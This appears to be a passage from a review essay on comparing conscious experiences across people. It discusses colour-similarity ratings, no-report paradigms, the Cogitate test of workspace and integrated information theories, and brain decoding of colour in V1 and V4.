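Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that similarity ratings may reflect people's concepts as well as their experience. The best evidence that the ratings do not reflect concepts alone comes from colour-blind people. In 1992, Shepard and Lynn Cooper compared judgements of colour names with judgements of colour samples. Colour-blind people arranged the names much as people with typical vision do, but they placed red and green closer together when they judged the samples. The colour-blind people in the 93-colour experiment also judged discs without names, and their map shows the same change. In both experiments, the ratings followed the participants' vision more than their knowledge of how colours are ordinarily arranged.

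A sceptic could reply that colour-blind people name the samples to themselves, get some of the names wrong, and then rate the names rather than the colours. This is hard to rule out for adults but less plausible for three-year-olds, who are still learning colour words but give much the same ratings as adults.

Bosten and Franklin raise a different objection, that the task cannot isolate the processes specific to colour experience. The visual system represents colour at many stages, from the cones in the retina to the cortex, and a difference between two people's tables could arise at any of them. They also point out that models of the early stages account well for maps of colour similarity. LAB's poor result in the alignment test does little to answer this objection, since LAB is a rough summary and not a model of the signals in the eye.

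The objection is strong against using ratings to find out where in the visual system colour experience arises, but weaker against using them to compare people. If Ann's colours look different from Ben's because her cones differ from his, the ratings may still reveal the difference in how her colours look. However, early processing could also affect the ratings without affecting the experience, and researchers could not tell from the ratings alone when that happens.

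Some tasks depend less on what people have learned about colour. Kawakita and colleagues mention measuring the smallest difference between two colours that a person can detect. Blind people cannot do this by remembering what others have told them, and knowing that orange lies between red and yellow helps sighted people little. But a camera can also detect small colour differences, so success at the task does not show that a person's answers depend on what they consciously see.

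## Experiments that look for the brain activity behind experience

Parts of the brain can register colours and shapes that a person never consciously sees. Before researchers use Ann's brain activity to compare her experiences, they need to know which activity accompanies conscious seeing and which would occur without it. Most have tried to find out by keeping what reaches a person's eyes the same and comparing brain activity when the person consciously sees it with activity when they don't.

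### The contrastive method

One common version of the contrastive method uses binocular rivalry. A researcher shows a face to Ann's left eye and a house to her right. She sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a blend of the two, and presses a button at each change. The images never change, so any brain activity that changes along with her button presses may belong to the neural correlate of what she sees. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys that had learned to report in this way. According to *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness* (Lepauvre and Melloni, 2021), activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, followed what the monkeys reported. Activity in V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, followed the images themselves more closely.

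Another version uses masking, in which the researcher flashes an image and shows a second pattern, the mask, just before or after it. Depending on the interval between them, Ann either sees the image or misses it. In 2001 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found that images people saw produced widespread activity in the frontal and parietal cortex that unseen ones did not. But when Delphine Pins and Dominic ffytche used stimuli at the threshold of visibility, the signal that best correlated with seeing the stimulus occurred at the back of the brain, only a tenth of a second after the stimulus appeared. The two studies link seeing to activity in different places and at different times, so a researcher would compare different parts of Ann's and Ben's recordings depending on which study she followed.

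### What the contrast picks up by mistake

Lepauvre and Melloni explain much of the disagreement by pointing out that seen and unseen trials differ in more than experience:

seen − unseen = preconditions + neural correlate + consequences.

Early activity at the back of the brain might therefore be a precondition, such as attention, and later activity at the front might be a consequence, such as storing the image in memory or choosing a button. If a researcher mistook a consequence for the correlate, Ann and Ben could appear to see a tomato differently only because it reminds her of dinner and him of his garden.

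Experiments on monkeys by Wilke and colleagues show how reporting can affect brain data. The monkeys looked at a red disk, and a field of moving dots then suddenly appeared around it, which can make the disk vanish from view for several seconds while it is still on the screen. The researchers adjusted the display so that this happened about half the time, and the monkeys reported whether they still saw the disk. In the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, neurons changed their firing about as much when the disk vanished from view as when the researchers removed it from the screen. Rhythms of 9 to 30 cycles per second in the same region also weakened. When the monkeys only watched and did not report, the firing changed as before, but the rhythms no longer weakened.

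Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022), in *The No-Report Paradigm*, object to concluding that the firing goes with the experience and the rhythms with the report, because the trials with and without reports also used different displays. Without reports, the researchers could not sort the trials by what the monkeys saw, so they used displays that reliably made the disk vanish or reliably left it visible. Ambiguous and unambiguous images can affect these rhythms differently even when the task is the same.

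### Experiments without reports

In a no-report design, the researcher infers what Ann sees from something she does automatically. If one eye is shown stripes drifting left and the other is shown stripes drifting right, her eyes follow whichever stripes she currently sees. The researcher first checks the eye movements against her button presses, then takes the buttons away. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues used eye movements and pupil size to track perception this way. Much of the frontal activity that accompanied switches in perception disappeared when people no longer had to report them.

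The monkeys in *A new no-report paradigm* followed a small spot with their eyes. During rivalry, the spot was in a different place in each eye's image, so the monkeys' gaze showed which image they saw. The activity of many neurons in face-sensitive areas changed with the image the monkeys saw, even though the monkeys reported nothing. The researchers could also decode the unseen image from the same population of neurons.

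Comparing experiences is harder because the pattern of activity in such an area reflects both the experience and something unseen. Suppose Ann sees the same face twice, with a suppressed image of a house in her other eye the first time and of a shoe the second. The two patterns will differ, and a researcher who measured the distance between them would overestimate how much her experience had changed. After researchers find an area that carries the correlate, they still have to find which part of its activity to compare.

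No-report designs depend on reports indirectly, since researchers use reports to check what participants' eye movements mean. They then assume that the connection still holds when nobody is reporting. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes how researchers subtract recordings made without reports from recordings made with them to isolate the activity due to reporting. This works only if removing the task changes nothing else. Duman and colleagues doubt that this condition holds, because people with nothing to do start to daydream. Some of the activity that disappears with the task may therefore come from the experience of the image, which a daydreaming participant no longer has, rather than from reporting.

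Block raised a different difficulty, which he calls the bored monkey problem. A viewer without a task may still think about what she sees, and her thoughts about a face may differ from her thoughts about a house. Those thoughts would follow the switches as closely as her experience does. According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, Block recommends "no-cognition" designs and cites a rivalry experiment that made the switches inconspicuous so they would not prompt thoughts. But if Ann cannot tell that a switch has occurred, it is hard to show that her experience changed.

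### Two theories that predict different correlates

Researchers can also choose between candidate correlates by testing theories that imply them. Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed global neuronal workspace theory, which concerns access, from an idea of the psychologist Bernard Baars. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at the same time without being conscious. A content becomes conscious when a network of frontal, parietal and high-level sensory areas amplifies and broadcasts it, making it available for speech, memory and planning. This is close to the global availability that Chalmers proposed as a bridging principle, but the theory also specifies the brain areas involved.

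In *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) calls ignition a key prediction of the theory. Ignition is an abrupt change in which feedback between distant areas sustains a signal that would otherwise die away. Some of the best evidence for it comes from experiments in which people look for two targets in a rapid stream of images. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) note in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that people tend either to see the second target or to miss it altogether.

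According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole and does not require broadcasting. The theory's defenders expect to find the right kind of network mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense, grid-like connections. They think Ann would still see faces if someone switched off her prefrontal cortex.

Few experiments have tested theories of consciousness against each other. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a survey in which only 15% of experiments ended up challenging a theory and 7% tested more than one.

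### The Cogitate experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of the two theories so far. Defenders of both theories and a neutral group called the Cogitate consortium agreed in advance on the design and which results would count against each theory. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

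The 256 participants all did the same task. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen, recorded 120 people, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, recorded 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters ("false fonts"). There were 20 examples of each, shown from the front, left or right for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, people watched for two rare targets. When the targets were, for example, one particular face and one particular object, faces and objects were relevant to the task and letters were not. In other blocks, letters were relevant and faces and objects were not. The angle never mattered for the task. The aim was to find where the brain carried information about an experience, and for how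 long. The experiment did not compare seen images with unseen ones, because all the images were easy to see.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers decode what people see? | Prediction held: category and angle were decodable at the back of the cortex | Mixed: category was decodable in prefrontal cortex, but angle only weakly and only with MEG |
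| How long does the activity last? | Met the agreed criterion: some activity at the back lasted as long as the image | Failed: prefrontal cortex responded when the image appeared but not when it disappeared |
| Which areas work in synchrony? | Failed: synchrony within the back of the cortex was brief, not sustained | Failed on the planned measure; a later analysis found a brief link to prefrontal cortex at the predicted time |

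To decode a category, the team trained a computer classifier on blocks where faces and objects were irrelevant and tested it on blocks where they were relevant. Using recordings from electrodes inside the skull, the classifier distinguished faces from objects more than 95% of the time from activity at the back of the cortex and about 70% of the time from prefrontal activity (chance was 50%). For the angle of a face (chance was 33%), accuracy was about 95% at the back but no better than chance in prefrontal cortex. With MEG, prefrontal accuracy was 35%, and even that may have come from signal leaking from further back.

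Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, since the blank screen is also a new experience. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern in the main analysis. A less restrictive search found one electrode that did, but it responded earlier than predicted. The recordings were probably sensitive enough to detect the pattern, because many of the electrodes responded when the image appeared.

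The results also fit integrated information theory less well than the table suggests. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the image was on the screen. Information about the angle of a face faded after half a second, although the face remained on the screen at the same angle. The missing synchrony was the most serious failure, because the theory depends on how parts of the network influence one another.

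### How each side replied

Giulio Tononi and other defenders of integrated information theory pointed out that only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that they had predicted synchrony at the wrong frequencies, since slower synchrony did appear for up to about three quarters of a second. The shortage of electrodes is a good reason to repeat the test. But if the theory's defenders can change the predicted frequency after seeing the results, the prediction was not very strict.

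Dehaene replied that his theory had predicted the prefrontal burst about 200 milliseconds after an image appeared, even an irrelevant one. He attributed the longer activity at the back of the brain to unconscious processing, which occurs even under anaesthesia. He thought participants probably became aware of each image briefly, then thought about something else and didn't notice it disappear. He added that they may never have been aware of the angle. He also expected a coarse electrode to miss much of the prefrontal code, because neurons for different contents are mixed together there.

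*GNW theoretical framework*, a later defence of the theory, adds that an experiment with only visible images could not test the theory's central claim about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This is a fair limit on what the results show, but it does not explain why there was no burst when the image disappeared. Dehaene's suggestion about attention might explain this, but nobody asked participants from moment to moment what they were aware of. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out tests of the same theories in monkeys and mice.

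In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both took part in the Cogitate study, argue that the search for neural correlates has reached an impasse because researchers assume that waking experience is a continuous stream. They compare experience to ragtime, which has offbeat notes and uneven rhythms. If they are right, an image can stay in front of Ann for 1.5 seconds without her having an experience of it that lasts 1.5 seconds, and neither lasting brain activity nor a short burst is automatically the better candidate for the neural correlate of her experience.

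If experience has gaps, matching Ann's and Ben's recordings second by second might pair a moment of her experience with a gap in his. Researchers would still need a way to find out when the gaps occur. If they asked Ann at random moments, the question itself might direct her attention back to the image.

### Integrated information theory as a way to compare experiences

If integrated information theory is true, researchers could in principle compare two people's experiences without asking anyone how similar they seem. The theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects in the brain, so researchers would calculate the structure of each person's experience and compare the two.

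Its defenders begin from properties that they think every experience has, such as being a unified whole and being composed of parts. They then look for physical systems with corresponding causal properties. To see what counts as a unified whole, take two units, A and B, each of which copies the other's state at every step. If A is now 1 and B is 0, the next state is certain to be A = 0 and B = 1. Now cut the connection from A to B, so that B's next state is random. The probability of that outcome falls from 1 to 1/2, which is a loss of

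log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit.

Cutting both connections would lower the probability to 1/4, but the theory uses the cut that has the smallest effect. If each unit copied its own previous state instead, cutting the connections between them would change nothing, and the pair would have no integrated information. The full calculation also covers causes and searches for the most integrated set of units.

The next step in the theory is to examine every combination of units within that set. A combination that has a cause and an effect of its own, beyond those of its parts, contributes a "distinction". Distinctions are related when their causes or effects overlap. The distinctions and their relations form a "Φ-structure". Its shape is supposed to account for what the experience is like, and its total, Φ, for how much experience there is.

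The theory would supply relevance, one of the five assumptions needed to compare experiences through the brain, because it specifies which physical property matters. It would also supply uniformity for exact matches, since the same structure means the same experience in anyone. If the theory is a kind of materialism, it is an unusual one, because Hendren and colleagues treat experience as more basic than its physical description. Because they start from features of experience and derive the physical side from them, they think their identity is less arbitrary than the one between pain and a brain process. The derivation still depends on their having picked the right causal property for each feature.

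### Why space feels extended

The most developed example is the experience of space. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) ask the reader to imagine looking at a large, dark screen, which seems like an empty canvas. A dashed oval flashes just left of centre, then two overlapping ovals, then one oval inside another. When dozens appear at once, the viewer sees ovals all over the screen but can no longer say where each one was. The ovals help her notice how regions of visual space are related, and the theory has to explain these relations.

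In a 2019 explanation, Andrew Haun and Tononi describe the canvas as a great many overlapping "spots", from tiny ones to the whole field. Each spot includes itself and may include smaller ones. Spots that partly overlap can fuse into a larger spot. Haun and Tononi argue that a grid of neurons, each connected to its neighbours, produces distinctions related in the same way.

A single row of four connected units, A, B, C and D, gives a simplified picture. If every unbroken stretch of the row contributes one distinction, there are ten:

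- four single units: A, B, C and D
- three pairs: AB, BC and CD
- two triples: ABC and BCD
- the whole row: ABCD

AB and BC overlap in B and fuse into ABC. The nearness of two units also has a counterpart in the size of the smallest stretch that contains both, which is AB for A and B but the whole row for A and D.

If Ben has the same four units but no connection between B and C, only six stretches remain (A, B, AB, C, D and CD), and none joins the two halves. If all the units were silent in both people, recordings of their activity would look the same, but the theory would assign Ann an extended space that it would not assign Ben. Haun and Tononi therefore predict that changing the connections within a grid should distort the space a person sees even if the activity stays the same. This prediction can be tested against theories that compare only activity.

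The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that, under this account, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human being. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which many people find hard to believe. If they are right to doubt it, the account's explanation of space also applies to things that have no experience.

### Calculating and comparing the structures

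Nobody can calculate the Φ-structure of a real brain. A set of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to examine. That is 1,023 for 10 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The relations are even harder to calculate, because 1,023 distinctions could form about 10³⁰⁸ groups to check for overlap.

Hendren and colleagues suggest working with simplified models or with "information structures", which researchers calculate from recordings and use in place of the full Φ-structure. This makes experiments possible now. But researchers can check the substitute against the full calculation only in very small networks, so they would not know how closely it matches the Φ-structure of Ann's visual cortex.

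A researcher who had both structures would still need a way to measure how similar they are. An earlier version of the theory used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, as if they were piles of soil. The current version, from 2023, uses a different measure to calculate integrated information, and Hendren and colleagues acknowledge that it does not provide a principled distance between whole structures. They suggest Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, the method used to match the 93 colours without labels. However, that method uses only relations between pairs, while the relations in a Φ-structure can involve three or more distinctions at once. An extended version is still in preparation. The theory currently offers an account of when two experiences are the same, but there is no agreed way to measure how alike two different ones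 are.

### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog published a more basic objection in 2019. Over any limited period, a network without feedback can do what a network with feedback does. Suppose a device receives a 0 or a 1 at each step and has to show whether the number of 1s so far is odd. With a feedback loop, it can combine each new input x with its own last answer y, which starts at 0:

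y_t = x_t XOR y_(t−1),

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. Without a loop, a longer chain of parts can delay the inputs and compute x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃ after the third step. The answer is the same, but integrated information theory gives a network without feedback a Φ of zero.

If engineers could "unfold" Ann's brain in this way, the result would say "red" whenever she would, yet according to the theory it would experience nothing. The argument then runs:

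1. Experiments on consciousness rely on reports or other behaviour.
2. Unfolding changes a system's causal structure without changing its behaviour.
3. Therefore no such experiment can show that consciousness depends on causal structure.

The critics conclude that the theory is either false or impossible to test.

Ellia and colleagues challenge the first step by arguing that reports count as evidence only because people are conscious, so agreement in reports cannot settle whether an unfolded system is conscious. Defenders can start from their own experience, test the theory on people whose reports they have reason to trust, and then extend it to unfamiliar systems. This approach is reasonable, but a functionalist can also start from experience and reach the opposite conclusion about the unfolded brain.

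Ann and Ben both have brains full of feedback, so only a milder version of the extreme case applies to them. Their wiring differs in many small ways, and some of these differences probably don't affect anything they say or do, including how they rate colours. The theory may still count such a difference as a difference in experience, and no similarity rating could confirm that it is one.

### From causal structure to felt quality

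A researcher who had calculated the structure for Ann's experience of red would still face Chalmers's Rosetta Stone problem of translating it into how red looks. With space, people can notice by introspection that one region contains or overlaps another, so the researcher has something to translate the structure into, but redness does not seem to have any parts that could be related in this way.

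Hendren and colleagues propose to fill this gap with similarity ratings. They call the rating experiments "extrinsic" because these describe an experience through its relations to other experiences. Their own "intrinsic" method describes the relations within a single experience. They agree with structuralists that quality is structure, but also with intrinsicalists that red has its quality in itself.

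Their plan for colour is to find the tightly connected groups of neurons that support colour experience, perhaps in early visual cortex, and calculate the causal structure for each colour, at least in a simplified model. Any two of these structures might be matched in several ways, for instance by brightness or vividness instead of hue. The researchers would therefore look for the feature that puts red closer to orange than to blue, as people's ratings do, and use it as a guide to the inner structure of the colours.

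If they choose the feature because it reproduces the ratings, its agreement with those ratings is no longer evidence for the theory. They could avoid this by using half of the colours to choose the feature and the rest to test it. A successful test would still concern only distances between colours. It would not solve the Rosetta Stone problem, which is to explain why one structure feels like red and another like green.

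Hendren and colleagues also think that inner structure answers Newman's problem, because each colour would have its own structure to fix its place among the others. But Kleiner's version of the problem applies to inner structure too. For space, defenders can reply that people recognise the relations in their experience. They can't say this about red until someone finds relations within it that people can recognise.

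### How the theory changes the comparison

The Cogitate results show that the choice of theory can affect an ordinary comparison, such as whether Ann had the same experience when she looked at two different images.

| Images | Could the team tell them apart at the back of the cortex? | In prefrontal cortex? |
|---|---|---|
| A face and an object | Yes | Yes |
| Two different objects | Yes | No |
| One face from the front and from the left | Yes | Only weakly, with MEG |

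If the content of Ann's experience is whatever her prefrontal cortex represents, and the recordings captured all of it, she had the same experience of both objects. If the content lies at the back of the cortex, her experiences differed. The common-sense view is that they differed, since a chair does not look like a lamp. A workspace theorist can agree and say that finer electrodes would have detected a difference in the prefrontal cortex. Until such a difference is found, prefrontal recordings are a poor basis for comparing experiences in this much detail.

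Block points out that a workspace theory does not need the prefrontal cortex to duplicate the representation of what Ann sees. The prefrontal cortex could hold pointers to representations elsewhere, much as a library catalogue gives the shelf numbers of books. The distance between two pointers would not measure how alike the experiences are, just as two books with neighbouring numbers may have little in common if the library numbers them in order of arrival. On this version of the theory, a researcher would examine Ann's prefrontal cortex to find out whether she is conscious of the chair, and the back of her cortex to find out how similar the chair looks to the lamp.

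Theories that agree on the location may still disagree about what to measure there. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige note that recurrent processing theory, which holds that local feedback in sensory areas is enough for experience, shares integrated information theory's prediction about the back of the cortex. A recurrent processing theorist could compare patterns of activity, but an integrated information theorist would also need to know how the neurons are connected, including the silent neurons. The two theorists could therefore disagree about whether Ann and Ben see the same thing, and successful decoding at the back of the cortex would not show which theorist is right.

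## Brain recordings compared with perceived similarity, within and between people

If patterns of brain activity determine how things look, and Ann finds red more like orange than like green, then red and orange should produce more similar patterns in the relevant part of her brain than red and green do. Researchers have tested this kind of prediction most thoroughly with colour. They have also begun to ask whether different people's brains respond to the same colours in the same way.

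### From activity to distances

Researchers use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare two people's ratings, but they can also use it to compare a person's ratings with her brain activity. A researcher shows Ann each colour many times, records her brain activity, and averages the recordings for each colour. Each average is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, electrode or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). The researcher treats each list as the coordinates of a point, calculates the distance between every two points, and correlates these distances with Ann's ratings.

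Suppose two groups of neurons fire at 10 and 20 spikes per second when Ann sees red, 13 and 24 when she sees orange, and 25 and 20 when she sees green. The table compares the distances between these patterns with her ratings from the earlier example. The last column gives the distances under the jumpy rule, where red and green had almost the same firing rates.

| Pair | Ann's rating | Distance in this example | Distance under the jumpy rule |
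|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 5.0 | 33.5 |
| Orange and green | 6 | 12.6 | 32.6 |
| Red and green | 7 | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| Correlation with ratings | – | over 0.99 | −0.67 |

Three pairs are too few to rule out chance. Eight colours give 28 pairs, and researchers usually shuffle the colour labels many times to see how often a match as good arises by chance.

RSA compares the distances between patterns rather than the patterns themselves, so Ann's neurons need not correspond one to one with anything else. Fleming and Shea explain in *Quality space computations for consciousness* that researchers can therefore use RSA to compare scans with recordings from single neurons, or human brains with monkey brains.

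### The choice of distance

Straight-line distance is only one way to measure how far apart two patterns are. Whether (20, 10) or (20, 40) is more like (10, 20), for example, depends on the measure used.

| Measure | (10, 20) and (20, 10) | (10, 20) and (20, 40) | More alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 14.1 | 22.4 | (20, 10) |
| Cosine of the angle (1 means the same direction) | 0.8 | 1 | (20, 40) |
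| Distance adjusted for noise | 8.9 | 5.4 | (20, 40) |

The cosine depends only on the ratio between the two rates, which is the same for (10, 20) and (20, 40). The last row assumes that each group's rate varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 5, and that the two rates usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). A rise in both rates could then easily be noise, so it counts for less than a rise in one and a fall in the other.

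Some recordings support using measures that ignore the overall level of activity. Fleming and Shea describe recordings from inside the skull in which activity dropped soon after an image appeared, but the differences between the patterns for different categories stayed stable for as long as the image was visible. Suppose Ann's response to a red patch starts at (20, 40) and settles at (10, 20), and the patch looks the same to her throughout. The two responses are identical by the cosine measure, which matches her experience, but the straight-line distance between them is 22.4. However, if the overall level carries information about brightness, a researcher who ignores it will miss a real difference between a bright red and a dim one.

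A researcher who picks the measure that best fits Ann's ratings of some colours has to test it on other colours.

### Colour in V1 and V4

The standard example is *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (Brouwer and Heeger, 2009). Brouwer and Heeger scanned five people with fMRI while coloured rings drifted across a screen for 1.5 seconds at a time. The rings came in eight hues of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a circle in the LAB colour space. Instead of attending to the rings, the participants watched a stream of letters in the middle of the screen and pressed a button when a black K followed a white one.

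Brouwer and Heeger then used a computer classifier to try to identify the hue from activity in each part of the visual system. Guessing among the eight hues would be right 12.5% of the time. They also looked for the two directions in which the activity patterns varied most, and plotted the hues along them.

| Area | Correct, all five people's data combined | Correct, average for one person | Arrangement of the hues |
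|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the first visual area of the cortex | 93% | 56% | Similar hues not always neighbours |
| V4, a later area with many colour-selective neurons | 73% | 33% | Nearly circular loop in hue order |
| VO1, next to V4 | 48% | 27% | Loop with one hue out of place |
| MT+, an area that responds to motion | 32% | 20% | Much like random noise |

V1 can be better for decoding and still lack the loop because decoding requires only that the patterns be reliable and distinct. If each of eight people always sits in the same chair, an observer can learn to identify them by their chairs, no matter who sits next to whom.

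In a further test, which depended more on the order of the hues, Brouwer and Heeger fitted a model to seven hues and used it to identify the eighth. The model interpolates, so it can identify orange as a new hue only if the pattern for orange lies between those for red and yellow. Accuracy in V1 fell from 81% to 45% when the hue was new to the model, but hardly changed in V4. A simulation based on differences between the signals from the eye's three types of cone reproduced much of the arrangement in V1. These results suggest that V1's responses are closer to the eye's signals, while V4's are closer to how colours look.

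Several details weaken this conclusion. The hue circle is weakly present in V1, since some other pairs of directions in the data did put the hues in order, but each accounted for less than 2% of the variation, against about 11% for the main pair. The loop in V4 was clearest when the researchers combined the data from all five people, although the difference between V1 and V4 held up statistically across individuals. The researchers didn't ask the participants how similar the hues looked to them. They used LAB for the comparison instead, which did poorly in the alignment experiment with 93 colours. Because an evenly spaced circle of eight hues has sixteen equivalent labellings, you can't tell from the loop's shape alone which point is red.

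### The structural similarity constraint

Fink and colleagues use this experiment to illustrate their structural similarity constraint, a test for neural correlates. The constraint requires the neural correlate of a range of experiences to share the structure of that range. Activity that lacks this structure may accompany the experiences or help to produce them, but it is not their neural correlate. V4 is therefore the best candidate among the areas tested for the correlate of colour experience. V1 probably processes colour at an earlier stage, even though a classifier can read hues more accurately from V1 than from V4.

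The constraint helps with the problem that seen and unseen trials differ in more than experience, because it compares visible colours with one another. But Fink and colleagues admit several limits:

- V4 matches the colour circle only better than the other areas, not perfectly, and another area might match it equally well.
- Different psychophysical methods produce slightly different colour spaces, and nobody knows which one is right. (V4 again gave the best match in a 2013 follow-up that used a different space.)
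- A coarse recording can miss a structure that exists among single neurons, or show one that is an artefact.
- Simple experiences have too little structure to test. If hunger and fullness are just two opposite states, nearly any brain area could match them.

V1 has a weak hue circle, so it passes the test along with V4 if a match in any pair of directions is enough, but fails if only the strongest directions count. The constraint therefore needs a rule about which directions to include. The scan alone does not provide one, because the strongest signal in it may not be the one the rest of the brain uses.

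The constraint also doesn't show whether activity is conscious. Fleming and Shea leave open whether the brain arranges unseen stimuli in similarity spaces too. If V4 arranged unseen colours in the same loop, the loop would fit the structure of colour experience without being sufficient for that experience. Fink and colleagues similarly allow that the prefrontal cortex might be needed for an experience to occur without having the structure that determines its content.

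### Later recordings of colour and objects

Electrodes on the scalp respond faster than scans and can show when colour information appears. In *Decoding visual colour from scalp electroencephalography measurements*, Hajonides, Nobre and colleagues (2021) briefly showed 30 people two striped patches at a time and asked them to remember the colours and orientations. The patches came in 48 hues, grouped into 12 bins for the analysis, and the recordings came from 17 electrodes at the back of the head. Decoding was especially good between 150 and 350 milliseconds after the patches appeared, and the classifier's evidence varied gradually round the colour circle. The strongest signals came from the side of the head opposite each patch, as one would expect if they reflected visual processing rather than silent naming of the colours. Hajonides and colleagues also measured the light from the screen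 and found that differences in colour contributed more to the decoding than small differences in brightness.

*Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* used a camera to image activity in the surface layers of the cortex while monkeys viewed eight hues. Hue decoding improved from V1 to V2 to V4, the reverse of the order in Brouwer and Heeger's human scans. The patches that responded most to a particular hue were small in V1 but larger in V2 and V4, where they often lay in hue order along a line or circle. The two results do not directly conflict, because the species, method and set of hues all differed. But the high accuracy in human V1 may partly reflect how scanners sample a large area, rather than how well V1 neurons distinguish colours.

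The shape of a neuron's response also affects the distances. Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016) report in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* that simulated neurons with narrow tuning best accounted for the monkeys' "glob" cells, which lie in colour-selective patches in and around V4. In the extreme case, if each cell responded only to hues within 45 degrees of its favourite, no cell would respond to both hues in a pair 100 degrees apart or in a pair 180 degrees apart, so the two pairs would be equally distant in the brain. Ann might still find the hues 180 degrees apart less alike. Neural distances may therefore follow her ratings for similar colours but level off for very different ones.

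RSA has also been useful for more complex images. In one experiment that Fleming and Shea describe, researchers collected separate judgements of how similar objects in 118 pictures were in colour, shape and function. Each kind of judgement matched activity in a different part of the lower visual cortex. So before comparing Ann's experiences of two objects, a researcher has to choose a respect in which to compare them, such as colour or shape. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, a 2026 review, concludes that neural distances often follow judged similarity in senses other than vision too.

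A match between neural distances and similarity ratings may reflect knowledge rather than appearance, just as the ratings themselves may. *The representation of object concepts across the brain* trained classifiers on responses to shapes and tested them on responses to the colours that went with those shapes, and vice versa. The classifiers failed almost completely in the early visual areas, but succeeded towards the front of the temporal lobe and in parts of the frontal cortex. In those areas, someone who associates yellow with bananas may have similar activity for a yellow patch and the outline of a banana, even though the two look different. If neural distances there match Ann's ratings, the match may therefore reflect what she knows about the objects.

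The task can also change the distances between brain responses. In the 2013 follow-up, V4 and VO1 responses to hues with the same name moved closer together when people had to name the hues. Naming the colours may have made them look more alike, or it may have changed V4 without changing how they looked. To tell which, the researchers would have needed similarity judgements made with and without the naming task, and even those might have shifted because people were thinking about names.

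### How a brain might use the distances

So far, a researcher has used the distances to describe Ann's brain. Fleming and Shea distinguish two hypotheses about how the distances could contribute to her experience.

On the more modest view, Ann experiences relations only between things she is experiencing. She sees that the tomato is redder than the carrot beside it because the patterns for both are active. Fleming and Shea compare a pattern to the level of mercury in a thermometer. The level indicates one of many possible temperatures, but a single reading does not represent the others.

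The more ambitious hypothesis, called the whole-structure view, holds that every experience depends on the entire space of possible experiences. An analogy is the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the map. If part of the map disappeared, the dot would no longer represent those relations, even if it stayed in the same place. In the brain, the permanent connections between neurons in a sensory area could serve as the map.

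Suppose researchers could silence the neurons that respond to blue and then reproduce exactly the activity that red used to cause. Red should look the same as before on the modest hypothesis, but different on the whole-structure view. The researchers would have to restore the old pattern exactly because silencing some neurons usually disturbs others, which could itself change the experience. Nobody has done this experiment. As indirect support for the whole-structure view, Fleming and Shea cite a study in which training two points in the visual field to work together changed how far apart other, untrained locations seemed.

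The whole-structure view would fit well with structuralism, but Fleming and Shea point out that researchers can use neural distances even if structuralism is false.

The ambitious hypothesis is hard to reconcile with versions of the workspace theory on which a sensory content becomes conscious only when prefrontal cortex represents it again in full. If both were true, prefrontal cortex would have to reproduce the whole colour space, not just the colour Ann sees. But prefrontal activity is brief, and tasks can stretch or compress the distances between its patterns far more than they do in sensory areas. Versions on which prefrontal cortex only selects or points to sensory activity avoid this problem, because the colour space can remain in sensory areas.

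Fleming and Shea also mention a result that could help exclude images the brain registers but the person does not see. In the rivalry experiments with monkeys, patterns for the seen face and the suppressed face varied along different directions in the space of possible activity. If the same is true of Ann, a researcher could leave out the unseen house or shoe by measuring distances only along the directions that represent what she sees.

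### Predicting one person's colours from other people's brains

None of these methods directly compares Ann's patterns with Ben's. Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, made that comparison for colour. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you’re seeing*, describes the steps:

1. Fifteen people watched a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across the screen, which showed which part of each person's visual cortex responded to which part of the scene.
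2. The researchers used these responses to translate every brain's activity into a common set of coordinates.
3. The same people watched expanding red, green and yellow rings, each at two levels of brightness.
4. A classifier learned the colours from some people's translated activity and then identified what another person was looking at.

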